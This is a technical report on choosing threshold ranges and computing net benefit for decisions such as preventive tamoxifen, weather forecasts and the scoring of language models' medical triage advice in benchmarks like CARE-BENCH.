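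The differences are larger for screening. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports that participants would accept 205 additional false positives for each life saved. It compares this with two breast cancer studies. Sicsic and colleagues estimated that women would accept about 48 false positives per death avoided, while Schwartz and colleagues found that 63% of women considered 500 or more reasonable and 37% would tolerate 10,000. The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement, and some must come from differences in the questions, since Schwartz and colleagues asked directly about false positives.

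People also change their answers as they learn more. In *Mammography screening*, citizens who received information and discussed it together said how many deaths a programme must prevent to be worth continuing. The share who would accept one death avoided per 1,000 women invited over 20 years rose from 25% at the start to 42% by the end. At first, only 21% of participants' recommendations about the programme matched their own limits for its benefits and harms, compared with 40% after deliberation.

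Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, is particularly hard to ask about. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 803 people in which 50% to 57% said they would always attend screening, even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for every death avoided. Only 33% could pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis. Many of the others may have accepted a trade-off they did not understand.

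An evaluator who relies on elicited thresholds should therefore explain the outcomes first, ask for the threshold in at least two ways, and widen the range if a person's answers differ greatly. Averaging across people would hide such gaps, as in the clot survey, where the median doctor appeared consistent even though individual doctors were not.

### Preventive tamoxifen

Guidelines are a convenient source of thresholds, but they may conflict or address different questions. Tamoxifen lowers a healthy woman's chance of developing breast cancer, but it raises her risk of blood clots, cataracts and cancer of the womb lining, and often causes hot flushes. Flores and colleagues found three thresholds in use for a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer: 1.66%, 2% and 3%.

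The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that advises American clinicians, reviewed trials in which tamoxifen cut the rate of invasive breast cancer by 31%. If that percentage is the same at every level of risk, we can calculate from each threshold how many women must take the drug to prevent one cancer in five years.

| Threshold | Harm-benefit ratio (w) | Women treated per cancer prevented, at the threshold |
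|---|---|---|
| 1.66% | 1/59 | 194 |
| 2% | 1/49 | 161 |
| 3% | 1/32 | 108 |

Among trials that used a risk calculator, the most common entry requirement was 1.66%. This figure shows whom researchers studied, but not who is better off with the drug. *Risk determination and prevention of breast cancer* describes 2013 guidance that used 1.66% as the cutoff for assessing risk and 3% as a possible threshold for advising treatment once side effects were taken into account. The balance of benefits and harms also depended on a woman's age, her race or ethnicity, the choice of drug and whether she had a uterus.

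USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2019) describes women with a risk of at least 3% as likely to gain more than they lose, but it gives no single cutoff for all women and lets clinicians identify others from risk factors such as family history. According to AAFP's *Offer to Prescribe Medication to Cut Breast Cancer Risk* (2019), a news report from the American Academy of Family Physicians, some commenters on the draft feared that the panel had lowered its threshold. The panel replied that it had not, and that the new wording acknowledged uncertainty about relying on a specific number.

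A decision curve from 1.66% to 3% can show whether this dispute affects the choice of risk model. Flores and colleagues evaluated four models over that range, and the best one did badly over the full range of thresholds. But the curve provides no evidence about which threshold is right. Someone who objects to 1.66% because of the side effects needs better data on them, or a conversation with women about how bad the side effects are.

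The range may also exclude the thresholds of many of the women concerned. USPSTF cites a meta-analysis in which only 16.3% of women at increased risk took a preventive drug, and several exploratory studies in which well-informed women showed little interest. Some of those women probably have thresholds well above 3%. We can't infer thresholds directly from the 16.3%, because low uptake has other causes too, such as most primary care clinicians never having prescribed these drugs for prevention. But if the aim is to help women decide, a guideline's use of 3% is not enough to justify it as the upper limit.

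### Weather forecasts and unknown users

Farmers, airlines and relief agencies all use a weather service's forecasts, but their thresholds vary, and the service can't ask each of them what a needless precaution costs. Meteorologists therefore plot a forecast's value against the cost-loss ratio, C/L, which is the threshold in Ångström's model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, gives the example of staging relief supplies before a heatwave. If staging them costs 1/20 of the harm from facing the heat unprepared, the relief agency's threshold is 5%.

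The usual measure is relative economic value (REV). As Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe it, a score of 0 means that the forecast is worth no more than knowing how often the event usually happens, and a score of 1 means that it is perfect. A user who knows only the usual frequency will either always take precautions or never take them, whichever is cheaper. These are act-on-all and act-on-none, so REV can be written in terms of net benefit:

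REV = (net benefit of forecast − net benefit of better default) / (prevalence − net benefit of better default).

The prevalence appears because it is the net benefit of perfect forecasts. At a threshold of 10%, where the better default has a net benefit of zero, REV equals net benefit divided by prevalence, so the abdominal pain system's REV is again 0.47. At 5%, where the better default has a net benefit of 52.6, its REV is 16.1/47.4, or 0.34.

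*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) uses REV to assess a modified version of Aardvark, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations. The original gives a single forecast, so every user receives the same yes-or-no prediction of an extreme event. The modified version produces an ensemble of 49 forecasts, and each user can act when the share predicting the event exceeds their own ratio. The paper defines extreme events as values in the top or bottom tenth of the local climate record, for variables such as temperature, wind and air pressure.

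One day ahead, the single forecast was worth using only for people with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was worth using for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore comes from helping people whom the single forecast doesn't help at all, including those who face a very large loss and can protect themselves cheaply. Ten days ahead, the highest REV at any ratio was 0.32 for the ensemble and 0.07 for the single forecast.

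That last comparison shows how summarising the curve by its peak can mislead. REV peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, here about 0.1, so the peak may not apply to users with other ratios. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the ensemble had a higher peak than the single forecast, 0.34 against 0.23. But the ensemble had value only for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast had value from 0.08 to 0.28. A user with a ratio of 0.27 would therefore have benefited only from the single forecast.

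Users with very low ratios are the hardest to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the AI models it compares struggle to provide value at ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind speed and a measure of air pressure. Ensemble size may be part of the reason. With 49 forecasts, the lowest probability above zero is about 2%, so users with ratios of 0.001 and 0.02 would receive the same advice. However, Alet and colleagues found that their model, FGN, improved on GenCast's forecasts of cyclone tracks, especially at small ratios and longer lead times, which they consider the most relevant to cyclone preparation.

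### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Software can draw a decision curve from 0% to 100%, but most of that range is usually irrelevant. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a cancer model plotted at a threshold of 80%. Nobody should demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, because that would mean considering a needless biopsy four times as bad as a missed cancer. Including such thresholds also makes it easier to exaggerate a model's usefulness. At a threshold of 10%, where real decisions are made, a model could be worse than biopsying everyone, yet its developers could report that it "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities".

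The article makes an exception for general prognostic models. A patient who asks how long they have to live may use the answer to decide whether to retire, start a project or visit their children, and no narrow range of thresholds covers all of those decisions. The exception may also apply to a general-purpose AI system when people ask it for a probability without saying how they will use the answer. It doesn't apply when the system recommends a specific action.

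A range can also be too narrow and exclude people without anyone noticing. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* (2026) evaluates a model for prostate biopsy at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%. The urologist in the 2016 paper thought hardly anyone would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. At 30%, the model leads to 65 fewer biopsies than a simpler rule but misses six more significant cancers. The 2026 paper suggests that higher thresholds may suit patients who particularly want to avoid a biopsy, and warns that none of the three is a universal cutoff. But its results don't show whether the model would help a man with a threshold of 10%.

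Vickers and colleagues say that patients don't need to help set the range, since an investigator can allow for different preferences by imagining, for example, a patient who dislikes medical procedures. This works only if the investigator imagines the preferences that patients actually have. In *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, a 64-year-old Australian woman said she would want a test whether the risk was "one per cent or five per cent", because she wanted to know that she was fine. A doctor might call a 1% threshold unreasonable, but she also wants reassurance, a benefit that a single threshold for finding cancer does not fully capture.

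One solution is to plot a wide range of thresholds but commit in advance to drawing conclusions from only part of it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) does this for a model that refers tissue samples to an expert. It plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only those from 5% to 30%, where a missed cancer is between about 19 times (at 5%) and 2.3 times (at 30%) as bad as a needless referral. Readers with unusual values can still find the net benefit at their own threshold, and the developers can't pick a favourable range after seeing the results. Extending the plot somewhat beyond the main range, particularly at the low end, would include most of the people an evaluator is likely to overlook, so it doesn't need to reach 95%.

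### Fixing the values first

The main alternative to a range is to set explicit values for the outcomes and evaluate the system at a single threshold. In a full decision analysis, researchers list the important outcomes, estimate the probability of each with and without the action, and assign each a utility. They can then calculate the threshold at which acting and not acting are equally good. A cost-effectiveness analysis also includes financial costs, usually by setting a maximum price for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.

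The case for this approach is strong. A hospital must eventually choose a single threshold for giving a drug, and it is better to choose openly than to leave it to habit. Explicit utilities can also correct intuitions that are badly wrong. In the clot study, more than 99% of patients would not have received the drug under the doctors' stated threshold of about 5%, but according to the decision analysis, patients benefited on average at any risk above 0.3%. If people can't give consistent answers about their own thresholds, a range based on those answers may not reflect any real preference.

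Full analysis can also handle more consequences. *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* describes how a National Cancer Institute team led by Gail studied tamoxifen. The team estimated how many cases of ten conditions, including strokes, hip fractures and cataracts, would occur per 10,000 women over five years with and without the drug. They made separate estimates for women of different ages and races. A reader who disagrees with the result can find the estimate responsible, whereas a urologist who gives a threshold of "10%" has combined every consequence into one number and may not be able to explain how.

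Advocates of decision curves accept much of this. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues reply that a decision curve requires only a reasonable range of thresholds, and that this is often enough. If a model is worse than the defaults throughout the range, people can reject it without measuring utilities, and if it is better throughout, they can adopt it without agreeing on their values. When the result is equivocal, Vickers and colleagues recommend considering a full decision analysis, possibly one that elicits preferences from a sample of people and averages over them. They also point out that a model can't guide decisions if people have no thresholds at all. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, there are no decisions to evaluate by net benefit.

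A fixed utility also doesn't remove disagreement about values. The decision analysis of clot prevention gave a threshold of 0.3% when it counted only health, and 1.0% when it allowed up to $100,000 per QALY. This choice cut the share of patients who qualified for the drug from 75% to 7%. *First do no harm* (Will, Nobrega and colleagues, 2001) reports a detailed simulation of preventive tamoxifen in Canada but still uses three levels of risk: 1.66%, 3.32% and 4.15%.

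An evaluator can combine the two methods by running the decision analysis under each side's assumptions and using the resulting thresholds as the ends of the range. For clot prevention, this would mean comparing risk models at thresholds between 0.3% and 1.0%. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout that range, the hospital can adopt it before deciding how much to spend per QALY. It still has to make that decision before it can set the threshold for treatment.

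## Scoring written advice that gives no probability

An evaluator can count true and false positives in written advice that gives no probability, but must first decide which action each answer recommends.

Written advice that gives no probability can be difficult to score. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) describes ChatGPT's reply to a dizzy user who asked what to do. The reply first advised the user to sit down and sip water, then said to call an ambulance if any of a long list of warning signs applied, and ended with questions about food, drink, numbness and walking. A reader could take this as advice to stay at home, advice to get emergency help or a request for information. Hua and colleagues think the right reply was a few questions with brief precautions, but a dizzy person would have had to read to the end to find the questions.

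### From a reply to an action

The evaluator should first define the action narrowly enough that two readers would agree on whether a reply recommends it. For example, "seek urgent care" might mean only going to an emergency department or also include a same-day appointment with a family doctor. The evaluator then needs to write rules for coding the replies and check the coding against that of human readers.

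CARE-BENCH, a test of medical advice for patients, shows one way to do this. It takes 500 cases from existing collections of medical consultations and questions and rewrites each as one to three messages from a patient. It tests a system after each message, for a total of 1,059 rounds. In every round the correct action is one of four: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent professional care, or recommend urgent care. Urgent care includes same-day care when waiting would be unsafe.

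A language model, GPT-5.5, is the mapper, which assigns one of the four actions to each reply. It receives the patient's messages and the reply but not the correct action, and its instructions are to code what the reply recommends, whether or not that is sensible. If a reply mentions several actions, the mapper codes the strongest one that applies now. It ignores warnings about symptoms the patient hasn't reported. If a reply recommends professional care and also asks questions, the mapper codes the care.

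Two people then coded 120 of the replies independently. The table shows how often each pair agreed.

| Pair | All four actions | Urgent care or not |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper and Reviewer 1 | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Mapper and Reviewer 2 | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Reviewer 1 and Reviewer 2 | 90.0% | 95.8% |

The mapper agreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. The sample overrepresented difficult replies, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. An audit should also report the direction of the mapper's errors, because at a threshold of 10%, missing one correct recommendation of urgent care lowers a system's score as much as nine false alarms do. Reviewer 1 disagreed with the mapper once at the urgent boundary, about a reply the mapper had coded as urgent.

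The results call for caution because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and was also one of the 11 models that Hua and colleagues tested. Reviewer 1 agreed with the mapper on 22 of 24 replies from OpenAI models and 92 of 96 from others. These figures show no sign of favouritism, but 24 replies are too few to rule out a small bias. The researchers also cut off replies at 300 tokens, about 225 words. They flagged 9.1% of replies that recommended too little care and appeared to stop mid-answer, so a longer limit might have changed the result.

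### How the answer format changes the counts

An evaluator can avoid having to classify written advice by making the system choose from a list. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 medical scenarios and presented each in 16 versions to ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI. Three doctors had determined how urgent each scenario was. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in more than half of the cases the doctors considered emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

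Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, trace that result to errors in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 came from four scenarios about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Of the 33 errors, 28 were in the asthma scenarios.

Hua and colleagues also cite the *Nature Medicine* study's finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. This figure and the 51.6% can't be used together in the net benefit formula because they concern different decisions. The 51.6% is about whether to go to an emergency department now, while the 64.8% is about whether to seek any care at all and includes cases where the system wrongly told someone to see a doctor in the next few weeks. Calculating net benefit for emergency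 care requires the number of people without emergencies whom the system sent to an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 scenarios to six other models, both in the original wording and reworded as a patient might write them. The models answered either with a letter or in free text. Two language models then coded the free-text answers. The last column covers the four emergency scenarios.

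| Wording | Answer | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies given too little care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of emergencies that received too little care tripled. Every patient-style free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to be seen that day. The coders had to classify these answers as either "emergency department now" or a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and they chose the appointment. Under CARE-BENCH's rules, many of these answers would probably have counted as urgent care and therefore as true positives.

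Forcing a system to choose from lettered options can also create errors. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the option for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers. The model answered separately in each format, so these experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the way it was coded. An evaluator should therefore test systems in the format that people will use, and report how the counts change under another reasonable coding rule.

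The correct answers may also be in dispute, which better coding would not resolve. A doctor reviewed 24 of the free-text answers, then looked again at 15 where the doctor's coding had fallen outside the accepted range or differed from both coding models. The doctor agreed with at least one of the coding models about what the answer recommended in all 15, but the doctor's view of what the patient should do fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six.

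### Net benefit as a straight line

A system that gives everyone the same advice, whether their threshold is 5% or 40%, has a single count of true positives and a single count of false positives once an evaluator has coded its replies. Only w changes from person to person, so net benefit is a straight line in w that starts at TP/n and falls by FP/n for each unit increase in w. The line becomes a curve on the usual decision curve plot, which has t on the horizontal axis.

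If one system has more true positives and more false positives than another, their lines cross where

w = extra true positives / extra false positives,

which is equivalent to

t = extra true positives / (extra true positives + extra false positives).

The system that recommends action more often is better below the threshold where the two systems have equal net benefit. Two straight lines can cross only once, so an evaluator comparing two fixed policies needs to check only the ends of the range of thresholds. If one system has the higher net benefit at both ends, it also has the higher net benefit at every threshold in between.

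The counts can change if the system replies differently to the same case. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran 40 emergency cases 20 times each through a language model that assigns an urgency level. On average, the model gave its most common answer for a case in 85% of the runs. Averaging the counts over several runs would reduce the effect of this variation, but Hua and colleagues used one reply per round.

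### A worked example with urgent care

Hua and colleagues tested the 11 models on 269 rounds held out from the development cases. Each model answered once with only the patient's messages and once with a short added instruction to give the next action, ask questions only if it needed the answers, and put urgent advice first. Their main measure is macro-F1. For each of the four actions, it combines the share of rounds needing that action in which the model chose it with the share of the model's choices of that action that were correct, then averages the four results. Macro-F1 ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it. Like accuracy, it does not account for a person's threshold.

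The correct action was urgent care in 51 of the 269 rounds and something else in 218. CARE-BENCH reports error rates, and each rate matches only one whole number of rounds, so the exact counts can be recovered. The counts, net benefits and crossings below are this report's calculations from those rates and do not appear in the paper. They use the results with the added instruction.

| Advice | True positives (of 51) | False positives (of 218) | Accuracy | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 5% | At t = 10% | At t = 20% |
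|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 36 | 84.8% | 164.0 | 156.1 | 137.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 18 | 90.7% | 160.0 | 156.1 | 146.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 32 | 13 | 88.1% | 116.4 | 113.6 | 106.9 |
| Send everyone | 51 | 218 | 19.0% | 146.9 | 99.5 | −13.0 |
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 81.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini Pro is more accurate than GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 has the higher net benefit when

46 − 36w > 32 − 13w,

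which means that w must be below 14/23 and t below 14/37, or 37.8%. Anyone who would seek urgent care at a probability lower than that should prefer GPT-5.5, which catches 14 more urgent cases at the cost of 23 more false alarms.

GPT-5.5 catches two more urgent cases than Opus 4.7 but causes 18 more false alarms, so it has higher net benefit only at thresholds below 2/20, or 10%. Sending everyone to urgent care catches the five cases that GPT-5.5 misses but adds 182 false alarms, so it has higher net benefit than GPT-5.5 only below 5/187, or 2.7%. A person cautious enough to have a threshold below 2.7% would therefore do better to go to urgent care without consulting any of the three models.

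Applying the same method to all 11 models gives the best choice at each threshold:

| Threshold | Highest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | Send everyone |
| 2.7% to 10% | GPT-5.5 |
| 10% to 43% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 43% to 44% | Gemini Flash Lite |
| 44% to 65% | MedGemma 27B |
| 65% to 96% | HuatuoGPT-o1 |

MedGemma 27B has the highest accuracy, 91.4%, but it misses 14 of the 51 urgent cases, while Opus 4.7 misses seven. HuatuoGPT-o1 misses 29 and causes only one false alarm, so it would suit only someone who considers a needless visit at least about twice as bad as a missed emergency. Gemini Pro isn't the best choice for anyone, because MedGemma misses fewer urgent cases and causes fewer false alarms.

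The added instruction also helped some people and harmed others. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, 63.4, up from 44.5 without it. At the urgent boundary, its false positives fell from 31 to 18, but its true positives also fell, from 43 to 39. A person with a threshold below 4/17, or 23.5%, was better off without the instruction.

The sample is small, and the crossing at 10% depends on a difference of two urgent rounds. If GPT-5.5 had caught one fewer, the crossing would be at 5.3%, and if it had caught one more, at 14.3%. Two errors by the mapper would be enough to remove the difference. The gap of 14 urgent rounds between GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro is much less fragile. The 269 rounds are not independent, because they come from only 123 cases. Every crossing would also move if urgent cases were rarer among real users than the 19% in this sample.

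The "needed urgent care" labels record what clinicians would advise, and nobody knows whether the patients would have been better off following that advice. Of the 51 urgent labels, 18 come from what the original clinician told the patient to do and 29 from a condition the clinician set, such as going to hospital if the symptoms worsened. Reviewers settled the other four. Where a condition was vague, the researchers wrote in a worsening severe enough to justify hospital care, so these cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

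### Advice with several levels

Urgency usually has more than two levels. The simplest solution is to draw a separate curve for each boundary between levels, since people may have a different threshold for each. A five-level scale has four boundaries. CARE-BENCH has four actions but only two boundaries, whether to seek professional care at all and whether to seek it urgently, because self-care and asking for information both fall below the first.

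Professional care was correct in 146 of the 269 rounds and premature or needless in 123. The published rates again imply the counts, which are 139 true positives and 59 false positives for Opus 4.7, and 138 and 70 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 is therefore better at every threshold at this boundary, although GPT-5.5 is better for cautious people at the urgent boundary. None of the 11 models beats telling everyone to see a professional when the threshold is below about 9%. That default may be reasonable for someone who can easily get an appointment.

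The two curves can be combined if the harms and benefits of each step up the scale simply add together:

total benefit per case = B₁ × (net benefit of seeking care) + B₂ × (net benefit of seeking it urgently).

B₁ is the benefit of seeing a professional when that is necessary, and B₂ is the extra benefit of going urgently when that is necessary. For a person with a threshold of 20% for seeing a professional and 5% for going urgently, Opus 4.7 leads by 13.9 per 1,000 on the first decision and GPT-5.5 leads by 3.9 per 1,000 on the second. GPT-5.5 is better overall only if B₂ is more than about 3.6 times B₁. The two thresholds don't show how B₂ compares with B₁, because each describes the trade-off in only one decision. It is usually clearer to publish both curves and let readers decide how much each matters.

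Collapsing a scale to a single yes-or-no decision also hides how far wrong the advice was. If the decision is whether to seek urgent care, telling someone with an emergency to book a routine appointment counts the same as telling them to stay at home. Hua and colleagues found that in most missed urgent cases, the advice was to seek non-urgent care. That error is serious, but probably less harmful than advice to stay at home.

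Heerschap and colleagues' results show how much a tool's error rate can depend on where an evaluator draws the boundary between urgent and non-urgent. They compared two tools on 10,030 emergency department cases, using a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. One was a prompted language model, and the other added fixed rules. The prompted model assigned too low an urgency to 67.1% of the level 1 cases, but placed only 1.9% at levels 3 to 5. The version with rules assigned too low an urgency to 85.1%, and placed 45.1% at levels 3 to 5. Grouping levels 1 and 2 as "urgent" would therefore reduce the prompted model's error rate in these cases from 67.1% to 1.9%, which would be fair only if staff treated the two levels in much the same way.

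*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* also reports "acceptable accuracy", which counts an answer as correct if it is exactly right or one level too urgent. The prompted model scored 86.1% on this measure, compared with 57.5% for exact accuracy. All but 0.8 percentage points of its 29.5% over-triage rate therefore counts as correct. In effect, this sets w to zero for over-triage by one level, as if moving a patient up the queue never delayed anyone else. That assumption is unacceptable in a crowded emergency department, and the paper itself cites crowding as a reason to avoid over-triage. The separate error rates are more useful. The prompted model under-triaged 13.1% of cases and over-triaged 29.5%, while the version with rules under-triaged 29.8% and over-triaged 27.4%.

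### Requests for more information

An adviser's best response may be to ask a question, but net benefit allows only two options, acting and not acting. The usual solution is to count a question as not acting. The question is then a false negative if the person needs urgent care now, and a true negative otherwise.

This works reasonably well at CARE-BENCH's urgent boundary but less well at the professional-care boundary, where asking for information was the correct action in 74 of the 123 negative rounds. If a model recommends an appointment in one of those rounds, it gets a false positive, even though the patient's answer might have shown that an appointment was necessary. Premature advice usually does less harm than needless advice, so an evaluator should count the two separately. Premature advice was common even with the added instruction. Of the 814 decisions where the models should have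 asked for information, they did so in only 33.5% and recommended non-urgent professional care in 338.

Many replies both ask for information and give advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made stronger advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. One example is advice to go to the emergency department if blood glucose is above a certain level. This may be better than advising an immediate trip if the patient has a glucose meter, but the reply also has to tell patients without one what to do.

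A quick way to handle replies that ask for more information is to score them twice, once as recommending the action and once as not recommending it. If the same system has the highest net benefit both times, the coding doesn't affect which system ranks first. If not, the evaluator has to continue the conversation until the system makes a recommendation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance and scoring the final recommendation. Every system that asks about a fever, for example, then gets the same answer.

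The evaluator can subtract the burden of answering questions from net benefit, as with an unpleasant test. Suppose a system asks 400 questions in 1,000 conversations, and a person would answer up to 200 questions to find one emergency. The questions then reduce net benefit by 400/200, or 2 per 1,000. Giving every question the same weight is too simple when a delay could be dangerous. If someone with signs of a stroke has to answer five questions before the system recommends an ambulance, the evaluator should count a false negative. A test can handle refusals to answer separately, by stating the penalty in the question.

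Scoring only the end of each conversation has a drawback too, because it ignores mistakes in earlier rounds. A real patient might have followed the early advice and never sent the later messages. On the public half of CARE-BENCH's test rounds, the models' average accuracy with the added instruction was 58.4% over all rounds and 73.9% on the final ones, though the final rounds' different mix of correct actions may explain part of the gap. The models got every round right in only 34.9% of cases.

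### Asking separate yes-or-no questions

Another approach is to ask the system for each decision directly. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models three questions about each case: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they come in for a visit, and do they need a test, referral or other medical resource? The answers can overlap. A cancer patient with new joint pain might take a painkiller at home and also arrange a visit. Each question then has its own counts and line without a mapper, although "visit" still combines a clinic appointment with a trip to the emergency department.

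The researchers compare two kinds of error, harm and overburden. Overburden means recommending unnecessary care. Their definition of harm covers care that is "inappropriately recommended or withheld", so it overlaps with overburden, but when comparing the models they use it to mean failing to recommend care the patient needed. An evaluator calculating net benefit should keep the two separate to avoid counting some errors twice. The evaluator should also check which answer carries the risk. A false positive on the home-management question keeps someone at home who needs care, so w for that question would usually be well above 1.

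Doctors had low rates of both errors, while most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often. The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because each doctor was scored against a majority vote of three doctors that included their own. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also well behind current ones.

The results on home management show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Llama 3.3 was right in 90.7% of cases and individual doctors in 85.4%. But on balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for "yes" and "no" cases, Llama scored 0.739 and the doctors 0.837. Accuracy suits a threshold of 50%, while balanced accuracy, a rescaled Youden index, suits one equal to the prevalence. Since the ranking differs at those two thresholds, the net benefit lines for Llama and the doctors should cross between them.

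Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote the cases, changing the patient's gender or making the message more emphatic or more hesitant. They then looked only at cases where the majority of doctors gave the same answer to both versions. On whether to visit, Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy fell by 16.3 percentage points and GPT-4o's fell by 6.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.5.

The models erred in both directions. When a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch sounded less sure of the cause, all five models began to recommend tests that the doctors thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient described a week of painful swallowing in slightly more hesitant words, four of the five stopped recommending a visit that the doctors thought necessary. A system's true and false positives therefore depend partly on how its users write, and an evaluator who tests only tidy case descriptions may plot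 the net benefit line in the wrong place. Counting true and false positives separately for each style of message would show how far the line moves.

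## Checking that the result will hold in deployment

The people who use a system after its release may differ from the people in the test set, and this can change which system is best. In the CARE-BENCH test rounds, 19% of patients needed urgent care. That share reflects how the researchers chose and rewrote their cases, and Hua and colleagues say the dataset is not a representative epidemiological sample. Among everyone who asks a chatbot about symptoms, the share might be closer to 2%.

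### Adjusting for prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a system catches, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. If both stay the same in a population with prevalence π, then

net benefit = π × sensitivity − w × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 51 urgent cases (90.2%) and raised a false alarm in 36 of the other 218 (16.5%). If 20 of every 1,000 people (2%) had an emergency, it would catch 18.0 of those emergencies and send 161.8 other people to urgent care needlessly. At a threshold of 10%, each needless visit counts one ninth as much as a caught emergency, so together these visits cancel almost all the benefit. The table applies the same calculation to four of the models. The results come from re-weighting CARE-BENCH's published error rates and do not appear in the paper.

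| Share who need urgent care | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | MedGemma 27B | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (test rounds) | 156.1 | 156.1 | 133.8 | 113.6 |
| 5% | 27.7 | 34.4 | 31.9 | 25.1 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 1% | −9.1 | −0.5 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

Net benefit is given per 1,000 people at a threshold of t = 10%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have equal net benefit in the test rounds, but at 2% prevalence GPT-5.5 is hardly better than sending nobody to urgent care. MedGemma does better than Opus 4.7 when prevalence is below about 3.2%, because it raises half as many false alarms. The threshold at which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are equally good also falls from 10% in the test rounds to about 1%.

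At this prevalence and threshold, one percentage point of specificity adds about 1.1 per 1,000 to net benefit, while one percentage point of sensitivity adds only 0.2. An evaluator preparing for a population where emergencies are rare should therefore test many non-urgent messages, because benchmarks that concentrate on emergencies measure sensitivity more precisely than specificity.

A short pilot can reveal a failure before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. If 2% of users need urgent care and the error rates match those in the test, GPT-5.5 should send about 18% of users to urgent care. If it sends 30%, either emergencies are more common than expected or the system raises more false alarms than it did in the test. A share close to 18% is only weak reassurance, because a change in how common emergencies are can offset a change in the error rates.

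The deployment prevalence is often uncertain. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose setting lower and upper bounds on it, using expert opinion, surveys or earlier estimates. They hold the cost ratio fixed and average net benefit over prevalences between the bounds, spaced evenly in log odds. If the bounds are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, for instance, about half the weight falls on prevalences above 1 in 1,000. This suits diseases whose frequency varies tenfold or more between populations. Their version of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. At a given prevalence, this adds the same amount to every system's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

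A system that gives probabilities needs a further correction, because the same symptoms imply a lower risk where the condition is rarer:

new odds = old odds × (deployment odds / test odds).

The deployment and test odds are each π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence in that population. Suppose a system is well calibrated at a test prevalence of 19% and gives someone a probability of 20%. If the prevalence in deployment is 2%, that person's risk is about 2.1%. At that prevalence, someone with a threshold of 10% should act only if the system's original score is at least about 56%.

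### When sensitivity and specificity change

Both formulas assume that the condition becomes more or less common, but that people with it and people without it each look the same as before. Flores and colleagues call this label shift. It is plausible for diagnosis, where a disease such as appendicitis causes the symptoms. It is less plausible for forecasts such as a ten-year risk of heart attack, where the risk factors come before the disease. For such forecasts, it usually makes more sense to assume that people with the same risk factors have the same risk in both populations, and to collect data on how common those factors are in the new one.

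The label shift assumption can fail for diagnosis too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the borderline between sick and well. Error rates therefore depend on how many such people a population contains. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare.

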